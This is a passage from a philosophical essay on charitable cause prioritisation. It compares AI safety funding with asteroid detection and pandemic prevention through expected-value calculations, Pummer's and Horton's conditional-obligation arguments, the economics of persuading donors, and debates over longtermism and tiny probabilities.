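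Matthews asked how anyone could tell whether $1,000 for MIRI would lower the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by 10⁻⁶⁶. Alexander replied that 10⁻⁶⁶ was absurd, because it would make the donation less likely to succeed than an invented chain of events in which a researcher wins the lottery twice and is then swept up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. His reply rules out 10⁻⁶⁶ but leaves an enormous range of believable numbers. A donor who wants to compare MIRI with a telescope needs to know roughly where in that range the true figure lies.

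By 2022 Yudkowsky had become so pessimistic about AI that readers took his argument as a reason to consider other causes. One asked whether people should instead concentrate on threats they had a better chance of averting, if the chance of making AI safe was extremely low. Another suggested that altruists should stop counting on an effort when its chance of success falls to around one in a thousand.

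The survival calculation weakens this objection. If AI has a 99 percent chance of destroying humanity, eliminating the asteroid risk adds only 10⁻⁸ to the chance of survival, because AI would almost certainly destroy humanity anyway. Pessimism about AI therefore lowers the value of reducing other risks as well as the value of AI safety work. It favours the other risks only if the prospects for AI safety work have fallen even further.

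### When later dollars do less

Even if AI safety offers the most risk reduction for the next dollar, it may not do so for the next billion dollars. People tend to fund the most promising work first, so each later dollar buys less risk reduction, as Kaas expected of asteroid surveys.

When returns diminish, a planner with a large budget should usually divide it. Let *R*₁(*x*) be the risk reduction from spending *x* on AI safety and *R*₂(*M* − *x*) the reduction from spending the rest of the budget, *M*, on asteroid defence. If the last dollar does more in AI safety than in asteroid defence, the planner can do better by moving money to AI safety, and the reverse. The best division is the one at which the last dollar does equal good in both:

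*R*₁′(*x*) = *R*₂′(*M* − *x*)

The exception is a case in which one cause remains better even after it has received the whole budget.

Suppose the next dollar's effect is 9*k*/*x* in AI safety and *k*/*x* in asteroid defence, where *x* is the amount already spent on that cause and *k* is a constant. A planner with $1 billion should spend $900 million on AI safety and $100 million on asteroid defence. If the multiplier for AI safety were 100,000 instead of 9, asteroid defence would get only about $10,000. Diminishing returns can therefore justify funding both causes even when the best split is very uneven.

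Donors also have to account for what others have spent. In the same example, suppose governments have put $300 million into asteroid defence and private donors control the other $700 million. Asteroid defence already has three times its ideal share, so the donors should give everything to AI safety. Even the last dollar they give would do nearly four times as much good there as it would in asteroid defence.

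A person with $1,000 has a simpler choice, because a gift of that size hardly changes the returns in either cause. They should give all of it to whichever cause is better at the time. Step 5 can therefore be good advice for each small donor but bad advice for the group if they all give at once and no one notices the returns falling.

Alexander faced a related difficulty. He conceded that, by strict logic, any money he did not spend on the best way of protecting the future should go to the next option, which could be the Anti-Lizard People Institute. He avoided this by limiting how much he gave to far-future causes and spending the rest on other things, which he admitted was unprincipled. A better answer is to equalise marginal returns. The institute should then receive money only if every better option has received so much that another dollar there would do no more good than the institute's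 first, which is very unlikely.

### When the next dollar does nothing

The method of equal marginal returns works only where returns change smoothly. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, criticised charity evaluators for assuming that they do. They imagined a farmer with a lump of hardened magma on her land, too heavy for one person to move but light enough for two. The first worker achieves nothing alone, but when a second joins, they move the lump together. A farmer who went by the first worker's results would never hire anyone, and the lump would stay in the field. Evaluators make the same mistake, which Côté and Steuwer call "myopic marginalism", when they treat the return on the last dollar as a reliable guide to the return on the next.

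Côté and Steuwer wrote about global poverty, but projects to reduce existential risk can be lumpy too. A space telescope can't find asteroids until it is finished, and an international agreement to restrict dangerous AI systems might achieve little until enough countries have joined.

The telescope is the easier case. It resembles a water treatment plant, which Côté and Steuwer describe as having a fixed cost knowable in advance, no benefit until it is paid, and steady benefits after that. Donors can treat the remaining cost as a single purchase. If a telescope needs another $50 million and would then lower existential risk by 10⁻⁷, it offers a reduction of 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ per dollar, provided the whole sum arrives.

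The agreement is more like Côté and Steuwer's main example, a campaign against a harmful custom that people follow because everyone else does. Footbinding lasted in China for a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority had given it up. Campaigners could not have known in advance how large that minority had to be.

The Shapley value divides the credit in such cases by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have arrived. Each of the two people who move the magma gets half the credit. But the calculation requires knowing what every possible group of participants would achieve, and Côté and Steuwer point out that campaigners seldom know this.

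A defender of expected value can reply that donors don't need to know where the threshold is. Suppose a campaign for an AI agreement needs some amount between zero and $100 million to succeed, with every amount equally likely. Suppose also that success would lower existential risk by one in 10,000. Each dollar up to $100 million then has a one in 100 million chance of being the one that reaches the threshold. Its expected effect is a risk reduction of 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹², the same as if every dollar lowered the risk by an equal amount.

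The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* applies similar reasoning to elections. It cites estimates that the chance of casting the decisive vote among n voters is between 1/n and 10/n, depending on how close the contest is. That chance is tiny in a large country, but the result affects the whole population, so the expected value to the public of a vote for the better party can be thousands of dollars.

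This reply works when the donor is unsure how near the threshold is. If everyone knows that a campaign needs $100 million and will never raise more than $20 million, another $1,000 achieves nothing. Donors should therefore find out what other people are likely to give before they fund a lumpy project. Knowing this matters much less for mosquito nets.

The reply also does not supply the missing probabilities. Côté and Steuwer argue that past campaigns are a poor guide to new ones, because thresholds vary from place to place and people disagree about which cases are alike. A donor may still assume that every threshold is equally likely, but then the 10⁻¹² comes from that assumption, whereas engineers can base the telescope's figure partly on known orbits and the performance of existing instruments. Côté and Steuwer think it is rational to prefer the option with the better-known odds, and equally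 rational to ignore that difference and maximise expected benefit. Two donors with the same evidence might therefore rank the telescope and the agreement differently, and both be rational.

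## Donors who will fund only one cause

Yudkowsky conceded that asteroid donors would not give to AI safety, but he didn't need to change his view of which cause was better, because their refusal doesn't affect how much good a dollar does in either cause. It does affect the best use of their money, which depends on the choice set, the options to which that money could actually go.

Suppose a sum of money would do one unit of good in an asteroid survey, 100 units in preventing pandemics and 1,000 units in AI safety, where a unit is some small reduction in existential risk. The same sum given to a museum would count as zero, even if it did good in other ways.

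| Donor | Options for the money | Best option | Place of the asteroid survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free donor | AI safety (1,000), pandemic prevention (100), asteroid survey (1) | AI safety | Last |
| Asteroid-only donor | Asteroid survey (1), keeping the money (0) | Asteroid survey | First |
| Donor choosing between asteroids and a museum | Asteroid survey (1), museum (0) | Asteroid survey | First |

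The survey does one unit of good in every row, and only the alternatives change. An adviser can therefore rank it last for one donor and first for another without contradiction. A donor who will fund only asteroid work still has to compare asteroid projects. If deflection research would do a tenth of a unit of good, the same donation would do ten times as much good if it went to the survey.

The other two donors also lose the protection against Pascal's mugging that Yudkowsky's argument gave, because the value of the future cancels out only when both projects being compared address existential risk. Someone choosing between a survey and a museum has to weigh a minute reduction in the risk of an enormous loss against a modest and fairly certain benefit. That donor's case for the survey has to rest on the survey's own probabilities.

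### What holds the money in place

The table takes each donor's limits as given, but some limits are firmer than others. An asteroid enthusiast who could give to an AI safety group may refuse because they think AI is harmless, in which case evidence might change their mind. But an enthusiast who has loved astronomy since childhood may still prefer to fund telescopes even after accepting every claim about AI.

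A person who runs a family foundation may have promised its founder to spend the money on asteroid risk. They could break the promise, but an adviser shouldn't urge them to, and should instead suggest asking the founder to release them from it. Some promises leave the donor more choice. *Whether and Where to Give* (Pummer, 2016) discusses people who publicly pledge 10 percent of their income to wherever they believe it will do the most good. They have not yet given the money away, so they can still choose both whether to give and where.

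The trustee of a fund set up by law for asteroid research may be unable to make a valid grant to AI safety, even if the trustee or the adviser would like to fund it. The legal force of such restrictions varies.

An adviser can reasonably treat a legal restriction on a donor's giving as fixed, and can usually treat a promise the same way. A donor's unwillingness to fund other causes is harder to classify, because the donor could end it by changing their mind.

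### What a donor would do and what a donor could do

Moral philosophers have long disputed a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) illustrates it with Professor Procrastinate, whom a graduate student asks to review a paper before a job talk. If Procrastinate agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will find a mediocre reviewer and get a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes it, the student will get no offer. Procrastinate is able to write the review, but she would not write it if she agreed to.

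Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take. Actualists think she ought to decline, because of what she would actually do after agreeing.

The dispute between actualists and possibilists also applies to charity. Timmerman (2019), in *Effective Altruism's Underspecification Problem*, imagines Sally, who has $500 and wants a concert ticket. If she keeps the money until tomorrow, she could give it to a charity that would save three lives, but she would buy the ticket instead and save nobody. If she buys the ticket today, the profits will be used to save two lives under a special offer. Actualists say she should buy it today, while possibilists say she should wait, even though she would then save no one.

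Suppose a donor could give $1,000 to an asteroid survey today, or hold it until December and then give it to AI safety, which would do more good. If they hold the money, they will in fact spend it on a holiday. Actualists say the donor should fund the survey, because what they ought to do now depends on what they would actually do later. Possibilists say the donor should hold the money, because they could still give it to AI safety.

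Each view has an ugly consequence. Actualists let people escape obligations by having a bad character. On their view, to take an extreme case, a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today ought to kill the one, even though he could easily kill nobody. Possibilists can give instructions that lead to the worst available result. They reply that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the review, and a separate obligation to decline if she isn't going to write it.

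Timmerman defends a hybrid view, on which Sally is morally obliged to save the three and can be blamed if she doesn't, but has most practical reason to take the offer that saves two. He concludes that people often have most practical reason to give to a charity that isn't the best one, for example because they will keep giving if the cause is close to their heart. On this view, the donor with the holiday plans should fund the survey now, but shouldn't assume that this fulfils their duty.

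The hybrid helps with future weakness of will, but Yudkowsky's asteroid donors are refusing now. Another example in the encyclopedia is relevant to present refusals. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck, and she is changing lanes illegally without speeding up. Given that she is changing lanes, she ought to accelerate, to disrupt the traffic less. Given that she isn't accelerating, she ought to stay in her lane. If she followed both pieces of advice, she would hit the truck. Holly Goldman (now Holly Smith), who devised the case in 1978, concluded that people deciding what to do now should not treat as fixed what they are freely doing at that moment.

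By that reasoning, AI safety remains an option for any donor who could fund it, even one who refuses to. An adviser is in a different position, because someone else's refusal is a fact to predict and sometimes to change. The asteroid-only row of the table is therefore a sound guide for advisers, but donors can't use it to justify their own refusal.

### Whether it is wrong to fund the lesser cause

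An asteroid enthusiast who could give to AI safety instead might be doing something wrong by giving to work on asteroid risk. Many people would find that absurd, since the enthusiast was free to give nothing. Their reaction assumes that anyone free to decide whether to give is also free to decide where, and Pummer argues against that assumption.

In Pummer's main example, one runaway train is heading for a stranger and another for a hundred strangers. You can stop either train, but only by putting your arm on the track and losing it. You may refuse, because losing an arm is a great sacrifice. But if you do give up your arm, it seems wrong to save the one when you could save the hundred for the same sacrifice. Likewise, a person may keep $1,000 or give it to an excellent charity, but acts wrongly by giving it to a much less effective one if both gifts would require the same sacrifice. Pummer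 allows "good" to mean expected good, so the principle can apply to small reductions in risk.

The proviso matters for the asteroid enthusiast because Pummer counts losses to a person's projects and personal concerns as costs, and giving to AI safety means abandoning a project the enthusiast cares about. The philosopher Jeff McMahan described a philanthropist who was fonder of dogs than of people, and suggested that the extra cost to her of helping people might free her from any duty to choose them over dogs.

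Pummer replies with a case in which saving the hundred would also give the rescuer a mild sore throat. Saving only the one still seems wrong, so a slight preference can't excuse a large loss of good. He is less sure about moderate sacrifices, and he suspects that a setback to a person's projects excuses less than a setback to their well-being. He also makes a possible exception for people who are very badly off or have already sacrificed a great deal. If funding AI safety does 1,000 times as much good as funding the survey, a passing interest in telescopes would not excuse choosing the survey, though a donor who has spent a career looking for asteroids might have a better excuse.

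The choice between asteroids and AI is in one respect easier than the choice between the trains, where saving the hundred means leaving the one to die. If AI and asteroids both threaten to kill everyone at about the same time, moving the money to AI safety improves the chances of the same people the survey would have protected, so no one is abandoned for the sake of a larger group.

Joe Horton identified an awkward consequence of this kind of view in *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Suppose you could save either one child or two by sacrificing both arms. It seems permissible to do nothing and wrong to save only one. This seems to imply that a person who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. An adviser who reasoned this way would tell the enthusiast to keep the $1,000, and the survey would lose a gift that does some good.

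Pummer (2019) sets out and criticises Horton's solution in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Horton holds that a person who is willing to lose their arms to save one child can no longer use that loss as an excuse for not saving both. On this view, they ought to save both or, failing that, one. Similarly, an enthusiast who is willing to give $1,000 ought to give it to AI safety or, failing that, to the survey.

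Pummer sees two difficulties with Horton's view. First, anyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it, so the view implies that nobody who makes a great sacrifice to help others ever does more than duty requires. Second, the view is oddly lenient towards people who are unwilling to help. If two people keep their arms and let the children die, it implies that the one who was willing to help acts wrongly but the one who was unwilling does not.

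Pummer instead proposes a conditional permission. He imagines one button that saves a hundred children and a second that saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Pressing either drops you into a pit of red-hot coals. If you aren't going to press the second button, it would be absurd to forbid you to press the first and save a hundred lives. He concludes that you ought to do the most good or none, but if you won't do the most good, you ought to do the next most or none, and so on.

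If giving to any cause would be the same sacrifice for the enthusiast, they ought to either fund AI safety or keep the money. If they are going to fund neither AI safety nor pandemic prevention, they may fund the survey or keep the money, but they may not fund the deflection research, which does a tenth as much good. Pummer's rule favours the same project as the table but doesn't require the enthusiast to give.

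Under his rule, whether a gift is permissible also depends on the donor's other options, which the table can't show. Giving to the survey is permissible when the only alternative is keeping the money, but it becomes wrong once the donor can also give to AI safety. Keeping the money remains permissible, even though giving to the survey would still do more good.

Pummer's premise is that it is wrong to do much less good when doing more would require no extra sacrifice. He acknowledges that thoroughgoing opponents of consequentialism, the view that an act is wrong whenever another would have had better results, dispute this premise. Sinclair (2018), in *Are We Conditionally Obligated to be Effective Altruists?*, bases a reply to Pummer and Horton on the difference between "thoroughgoing" and "half-hearted" opposition to consequentialism. Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, argues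 that conditional duties of this kind cover only a narrow range of actual gifts.

Effective altruism, the movement that urges people to give where their money does the most good, professes to be open to different moral views, causes and kinds of evidence. In *Effectiveness and Ecumenicity*, Lim argues that the movement's criticisms of supposedly less effective charities are inconsistent with that openness, and that people may justifiably support charities it doesn't recommend.

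Berkey's point weakens the case for a duty most among these donors. The duty is clearest for donors who care equally about both causes, but they need little persuading. It is most doubtful for people strongly attached to asteroid defence, the donors Yudkowsky had in mind. An adviser can't expect to settle the matter by telling them that their gift is wrong.

### When to ask a donor to switch

The adviser can still try to persuade these donors to fund another cause. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who will give to charity tomorrow if he reads the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, but will buy video games if he spends the evening playing them. An adviser's arguments could change a donor's giving in the same way. The adviser doesn't know in advance whether they will, so has to estimate the probability.

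Suppose a donor offers a gift to asteroid defence, and let the good it would do there be 1. The same money would do *k* times as much good in AI safety. If the adviser asks the donor to switch, there is a chance *q* that they agree and a chance *r* that they take offence and give nothing. Otherwise they give to asteroid defence as planned. The expected good from asking is

*qk* + (1 − *q* − *r*) = 1 + *q*(*k* − 1) − *r*.

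Accepting the gift without comment yields 1, so asking is better when

*q*(*k* − 1) > *r*.

If *k* is 1,000 and there is a 50 percent chance of losing the gift, *q* need only exceed 0.5/999, or about 0.05 percent. With 10,000 such donors giving equal amounts, accepting all the gifts yields 10,000 units. If the adviser asks everyone to switch, 5,000 leave. If six of the others switch, they contribute 6,000 units and the remaining 4,994 contribute one each, for a total of 10,994. If only five switch, the total is 9,995, slightly less than if the adviser had not asked.

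The required chance of success rises quickly as the difference between the causes shrinks:

| AI safety compared with asteroid defence | Required *q* if *r* is 5% | Required *q* if *r* is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as good | 5% | 50% |
| 10 times as good | 0.56% | 5.6% |
| 100 times as good | 0.05% | 0.51% |
| 1,000 times as good | 0.005% | 0.05% |

Pummer considers the objection that readers who accept his view will stop giving altogether. He answers that even if many did, a small proportion switching to much better charities would make up for it. He adds that if someone stopped giving merely to avoid the wrong of giving badly, we could say either that they acted wrongly or that they acted permissibly from a poor motive.

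The philosopher Bernard Williams warned that Singer's demanding appeals would probably produce "a defensive and resentful contraction of concern", but Timmerman cites Ben Sachs, who found "no solid basis" for thinking that such appeals backfire. Neither remark gives a value for *q* or *r*, which would require measuring how donors respond.

A donor who takes offence may also tell friends. If each request lost asteroid defence an average of ten gifts instead of half a gift, *q* would have to exceed 10/999, or about 1 percent. An adviser can reduce this risk by accepting the current gift and bringing up AI safety before the next one.

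### The price of persuasion

The 0.05 percent threshold assumes that asking is free. Suppose instead that the gift is *G* dollars and that persuasion costs *C* dollars, which the adviser could otherwise have put into AI safety. Asking is then worthwhile only if

*G*[*q*(*k* − 1) − *r*] > *Ck*.

For a $1,000 gift, with *k* at 1,000 and *r* at 50 percent, the adviser should spend no more than $9.49 on the attempt if *q* is 1 percent. If *q* is 0.1 percent, which is twice the threshold for free persuasion, the limit is about 50 cents, or 36 seconds of conversation at $50 an hour.

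A larger *k* barely strengthens the case for trying to move a donor's money, because it also raises the value of what the adviser gives up. When *k* is very large, the condition comes close to *qG* > *C*, so the adviser must expect to move more money than they spend trying. For a gift of $1 million, even a 0.1 percent chance would justify spending about $499. It therefore makes sense for advisers to talk at length with large donors and write a paragraph on a website for everyone else.

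### Honesty towards the donor

The inequality also leaves out what the adviser may say. Critics of possibilism point out that a friend who knows Procrastinate well ought to advise her to decline the review, which suggests that she ought to decline. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some possibilists reply that the friend should give whatever advice leads to the best result, even if it is false. In Fred Feldman's example, a child always does the opposite of what adults say, so if hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell the child to turn right.

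An adviser who took this as a model might try to keep a gift by telling an enthusiast that asteroid surveys are the best protection humanity can buy, or try to raise *q* by exaggerating the danger from AI. But the donor is an adult who has asked for information to help them decide how to use their own money, and emergencies that could excuse deceiving them seldom arise.

The adviser can keep the gift without lying. "If you want to fund asteroid work, this survey is the best choice" is true, and it may be a complete answer for a donor who asked only about asteroid projects, but it would mislead one who asked how to do the most to protect humanity. The adviser owes that second donor their real opinion, including the view that AI safety would do far more, even if the inequality implies that silence is better. Advisers should use the calculation only when they are free not to raise the subject.

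### Doubt about how much better AI safety is

The analysis so far has treated *k* as known. Rethink Priorities' *We should be more uncertain about cause prioritization* observes that effective altruists are sceptical of even high-quality studies until they are corroborated, although such studies generally provide more robust evidence than the philosophical and empirical claims used to compare causes. Karnofsky's correction would shrink an estimate that AI safety is 1,000 times as good as asteroid defence.

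An adviser who knows fairly well what the survey achieves can use the average value of *k*. If there is a 10 percent chance that AI safety is 1,000 times as good as the survey and a 90 percent chance that it achieves nothing, the average is 100, and the required *q* rises from 0.05 percent to about 0.5 percent. The possibility of harm has a larger effect. If AI safety work were equally likely to do 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, the average would be zero, and the adviser should leave the gift where it is, no matter how easily the donor could be persuaded.

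Averaging the ratio of two causes' value can mislead when both values are uncertain. Suppose an adviser thinks it equally likely that AI safety is 1,000 times as good as asteroid defence and that asteroid defence is 1,000 times as good as AI safety. The average of 1,000 and 0.001 is about 500, which seems a strong reason to ask asteroid donors to switch. But averaging the inverse ratio makes asteroid defence about 500 times as good, which seems an equally strong reason to ask AI safety donors to switch. To avoid this, the adviser should estimate each cause's expected risk reduction per dollar separately before dividing one by the other.

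## Asteroid detection and the case for acting on small probabilities

A donor who will fund only asteroid work has to judge an asteroid survey by its own small chance of preventing a catastrophe, because the donor won't fund other work with a higher chance. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimated that small chance and argued for acting on it. Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face today, the effects on the far future, a century or more from now, matter most.

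### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill's benchmark for helping people now is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. To compare bednets with preventing extinction, they estimate how many people will live in the future if humanity survives. Their main estimate is an expected 10²⁴ lives, which allows for some chance that humanity settles space or creates conscious digital minds. They also give a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴, roughly the number of people who would live if humanity stayed on Earth for another million years.

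Greaves and MacAskill start with the Spaceguard Survey, NASA's search for large asteroids near Earth, which had cost $71 million by 2012. They estimate that it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. Kaas's figures for past surveys imply a reduction 2,000 times larger. Kaas assumed that an impact as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs would certainly end humanity and that deflection would work. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across would have a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and that a warning would let people reduce that chance by a twentieth. A twentieth of 1 percent is one in 2,000, which accounts for the difference between the estimates.

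Further searching does less good, because the remaining chance of such an impact in the next hundred years is only about one in 150 million. The chance that finding the remaining asteroids would prevent extinction is therefore

1/150,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻¹²,

or one in 300 billion. The search would cost at most $1.2 billion, a figure that Greaves and MacAskill take from Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* Each $100 then lowers the risk by about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹, which amounts to roughly 300,000 future lives on the main estimate.

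In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next century at one in 22,000 and assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1 percent. For AI, they assume at least a 0.1 percent chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent it in at least 1 percent of the cases where it would otherwise happen.

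| Use of $100 | Lives saved if the future holds 10²⁴ | If it holds 10¹⁸ | If it holds 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (present lives only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic prevention | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Pandemic prevention does nearly 700 times as much good per dollar as asteroid detection in every column, because the size of the future cancels out. The true gap may be wider, because $250 billion is at the top of the expected range of costs and would pay for health care in general rather than measures aimed at extinction. AI work does more than three million times as much good per dollar as asteroid detection. Greaves and MacAskill concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figure, but even if it were a thousand times too high, AI work would still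 be thousands of times better. On their own numbers, a donor who can fund anything should not fund asteroid detection.

The comparison with bednets is much less secure. Asteroid detection matches them only if the expected number of future lives is about 9 × 10¹⁶, which lies between the restricted and low estimates. The match also depends on counting future lives as much as present ones. Greaves and MacAskill accept that discounting well-being even modestly, merely because it comes later, would defeat their argument.

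The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that estimates of the number of future lives are usually too high. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarises two of his reasons: people saved from one catastrophe may die in another, and populations may shrink as countries grow richer. The first reason can greatly reduce the estimate. If humanity faced Ord's one in six risk in every century, it could expect to survive only about five more centuries. At ten billion lives per century, that is 5 × 10¹⁰ future lives, and $100 of asteroid detection would save about a hundred-millionth of a life.

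One commenter on Mathers's post pointed to the usual reply, that the present may be a "time of perils" after which existential risk falls to almost nothing. A one in ten chance of a safe future containing 10¹⁸ lives would be enough for asteroid detection to match bednets. Someone who gives to asteroid defence for the sake of the far future is therefore also betting that humanity will get the other risks under control.

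### An option open to every free dollar

Asteroid detection can serve as Greaves and MacAskill's example even if it is much worse than the alternatives. They chose it because its effects are easier to estimate than those of pandemic or AI work, and their argument needs only one option whose long-term benefits exceed the best short-term benefits available. Yudkowsky had used fungibility to argue for moving money away from unlikely interventions. Greaves and MacAskill use it in the opposite direction, to argue that anyone free to fund asteroid monitoring has at least that good a way to help the far future, even if they choose something better.

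Trammell, a commenter on Mathers's post, set out a simple version of the argument. Suppose the best short-term charity does one unit of good per dollar and asteroid detection does more than two. The best option overall must then also do more than two units. At most one of those can be short-term good, so most of the best option's value lies in the long term, whether that option is AI safety, pandemic prevention or something nobody has yet thought of. On the low estimate, asteroid detection does about eleven times as much good per dollar as bednets, well above the factor of two the argument needs. On the restricted estimate, bednets do about 900 times as much good per dollar as asteroid detection, and the argument would have to start from AI instead.

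Trammell was answering Thorstad, in *The scope of longtermism*, which asks in how many decisions the best option is one whose long-term benefits exceed any available short-term effect. Thorstad thinks there are few, for three reasons:

- Large, lasting effects are often extremely unlikely. If an action's long-term effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives saved, the chance of saving more than fifty is below one in a million. Thorstad (2021), an earlier version of the paper, notes that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s.
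- Possible benefits and harms tend to cancel out when there is little evidence about either. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into the founder's chief opponent.
- People don't know about most of their options. Treating a particular seventeen children for blindness on particular days might transform the world's future, but a donor with $5,000 has no way of finding those children.

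Thorstad accepts that the decision to fund the Spaceguard Survey largely avoids these problems, because extinction is permanent, astronomers can forecast orbits far ahead, and Congress knew that it could pay for telescopes. He estimates that the survey cost $7 per future life, assuming a future of only 10¹³ lives, but his own assumptions imply a higher figure. He says that asteroids more than a kilometre across strike about once in 6,000 centuries and that such an impact would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction. Multiplying both probabilities gives about $42,000 per life, whereas the $7 figure leaves out the first. At $42,000 per life, the survey would be less cost-effective than bednets. With a future of 10¹⁸ lives, it would be far more cost-effective than bednets, provided that a warning gave people a reasonable chance of saving themselves.

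Thorstad is more doubtful about AI and pandemics because the evidence is thinner and efforts can backfire. He notes that effective altruists put at least $30 million into OpenAI, hoping to make the industry safer, and were later disappointed with the company.

Trammell replied that *The case for strong longtermism* had already answered this. Most actions may have unpredictable effects, but a person deciding where to give a dollar can always give it to asteroid monitoring. Greaves and MacAskill name the Planetary Society and the B612 Foundation as organisations that accept such gifts. Trammell also questioned the evidence from Hiroshima. The city could have regained its old population and still be permanently ten years behind where it would otherwise have been.

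Another commenter, Karthik Tadepalli, objected that longtermists mostly fund AI work, so defending them with an intervention they don't favour proves little. Trammell answered that he meant the argument to persuade people who doubt the AI estimates, not to defend AI work. A third commenter, David T, doubted that asteroid monitoring still needs money and thought that a high risk from AI would make the benefits of monitoring short-lived.

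If asteroid monitoring does twice as much good as the best short-term charity, Trammell is right about dollars that can go anywhere, because Thorstad's concession about asteroids then covers every such dollar. But Trammell's reply doesn't show that AI spending does any good, and it doesn't apply to money that cannot reach an asteroid charity. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, give the example of a transport minister choosing how to spend a city's transport budget. The minister can't send it to AI safety research, because higher authorities or the courts would stop the transfer.

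### After the best opportunities are funded

Greaves and Tarsney distinguish two versions of longtermism. On the minimal version, philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should put considerably more resources into reducing risks from technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. On the expansive version, the far future can be improved in many very different ways, effects on it determine the best choice in nearly every decision, and this would remain true for decades even if more than half the world's income went to such work. They think the usual arguments support only the minimal version.

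Some money that can't move directly might still have indirect effects. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a person who each month gives half of what is left in her bank account to an organisation working against engineered pandemics. Whenever she chooses a cheaper breakfast, she adds a little to that donation. If preventing extinction is billions of times better than other uses of money, even these tiny additions could outweigh the pleasure of a better breakfast. If it is only ten or a hundred times better, they probably don't. Most people, however, give nothing to such causes.

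How much money the cause could absorb also depends on this ratio. In one of Greaves and Tarsney's examples, the world spends 0.001 percent of its income on existential risk, about $1 billion a year, and the value of another dollar falls in inverse proportion to the total spent. If the next dollar does ten times as much good as giving it to someone living on $500 a year, the best level of spending is about 0.25 percent of world income. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best level is about 71 percent. Greaves and Tarsney think reasonable people could hold either view. MacAskill and Greaves say they aren't sure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best long-term projects.

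Asteroid detection would reach its limit much sooner. On Newberry's figure, $1.2 billion would be enough to find almost all the remaining asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, and further spending on the search would achieve almost nothing. Trammell's argument would then need a different long-term option, such as pandemic prevention, whose effects are harder to forecast.

### One in a million and one in 360 quadrillion

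An asteroid-only donor might accept all these estimates and still think the probabilities too small to take seriously. One forum writer answers this doubt with examples from aviation safety. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and fewer than one flight in a million ends in a fatal crash because of it. Airlines still use aircraft that can land on the remaining engine, and pilots rehearse engine failures that they will probably never face. A pilot who skipped one training session would almost certainly be fine, but nobody regards the training as a case of Pascal's mugging. The writer concludes that people shouldn't dismiss a risk as too small to matter if it is at least one in a million.

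Greaves and MacAskill use similar examples, such as seat belts. It isn't fanatical to wear one on a 500-mile drive, even though the chance of dying is only about one in a million.

The table shows the size of each risk, the chance that a programme averts it, and the chance that a single donation does. The figures follow from Greaves and MacAskill's inputs, assuming that every dollar in a programme contributes equally.

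| Programme and cost | Chance of catastrophe in the next century | Chance that the programme prevents it | Chance that a $1,000 gift prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and policy, $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 billion |
| Stronger health systems, $250 billion | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 550 trillion |
| Asteroid detection, $1.2 billion | 1 in 15 billion | 1 in 300 billion | 1 in 360 quadrillion |

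The AI programme as a whole passes the one in a million test, although a single donor's gift does not. Asteroid detection fails the test at every stage. The forum writer cites asteroid defence as a sensible precaution and puts the chance of a "planet killer" impact at between one in a million and one in ten million per century. That estimate doesn't account for the large asteroids astronomers have already ruled out, or for the possibility that people would survive an impact. With both included, the example of airline safety gives little support to a search for the last few giant asteroids.

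The result also depends on how much activity a person counts at once. The forum writer acknowledges that crossing one road without looking is fairly safe, but doing so for a lifetime is not. Over a hundred million years, humanity could expect to encounter about one asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, keeping watch for that whole period would have roughly a one in 2,000 chance of preventing extinction. That chance easily passes the test, but today's donors are funding only a very small part of that watch.

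A commenter on the same post suggested judging small probabilities by the evidence behind them instead of by their size, so that a one in a trillion chance based on long observation would count for more than a made-up number. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid collision from known orbits and past impacts, but the 1 percent chance of extinction and the 5 percent benefit of a warning are assumptions. If a warning reduced the danger by 0.05 percent instead, the programme would do a hundredth as much good, and nobody has observed an impact that could show which figure is right.

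### Whether to discount tiny probabilities

Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, a thousand times as many as the certain option, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always prefers such a gamble when the prize is large enough.

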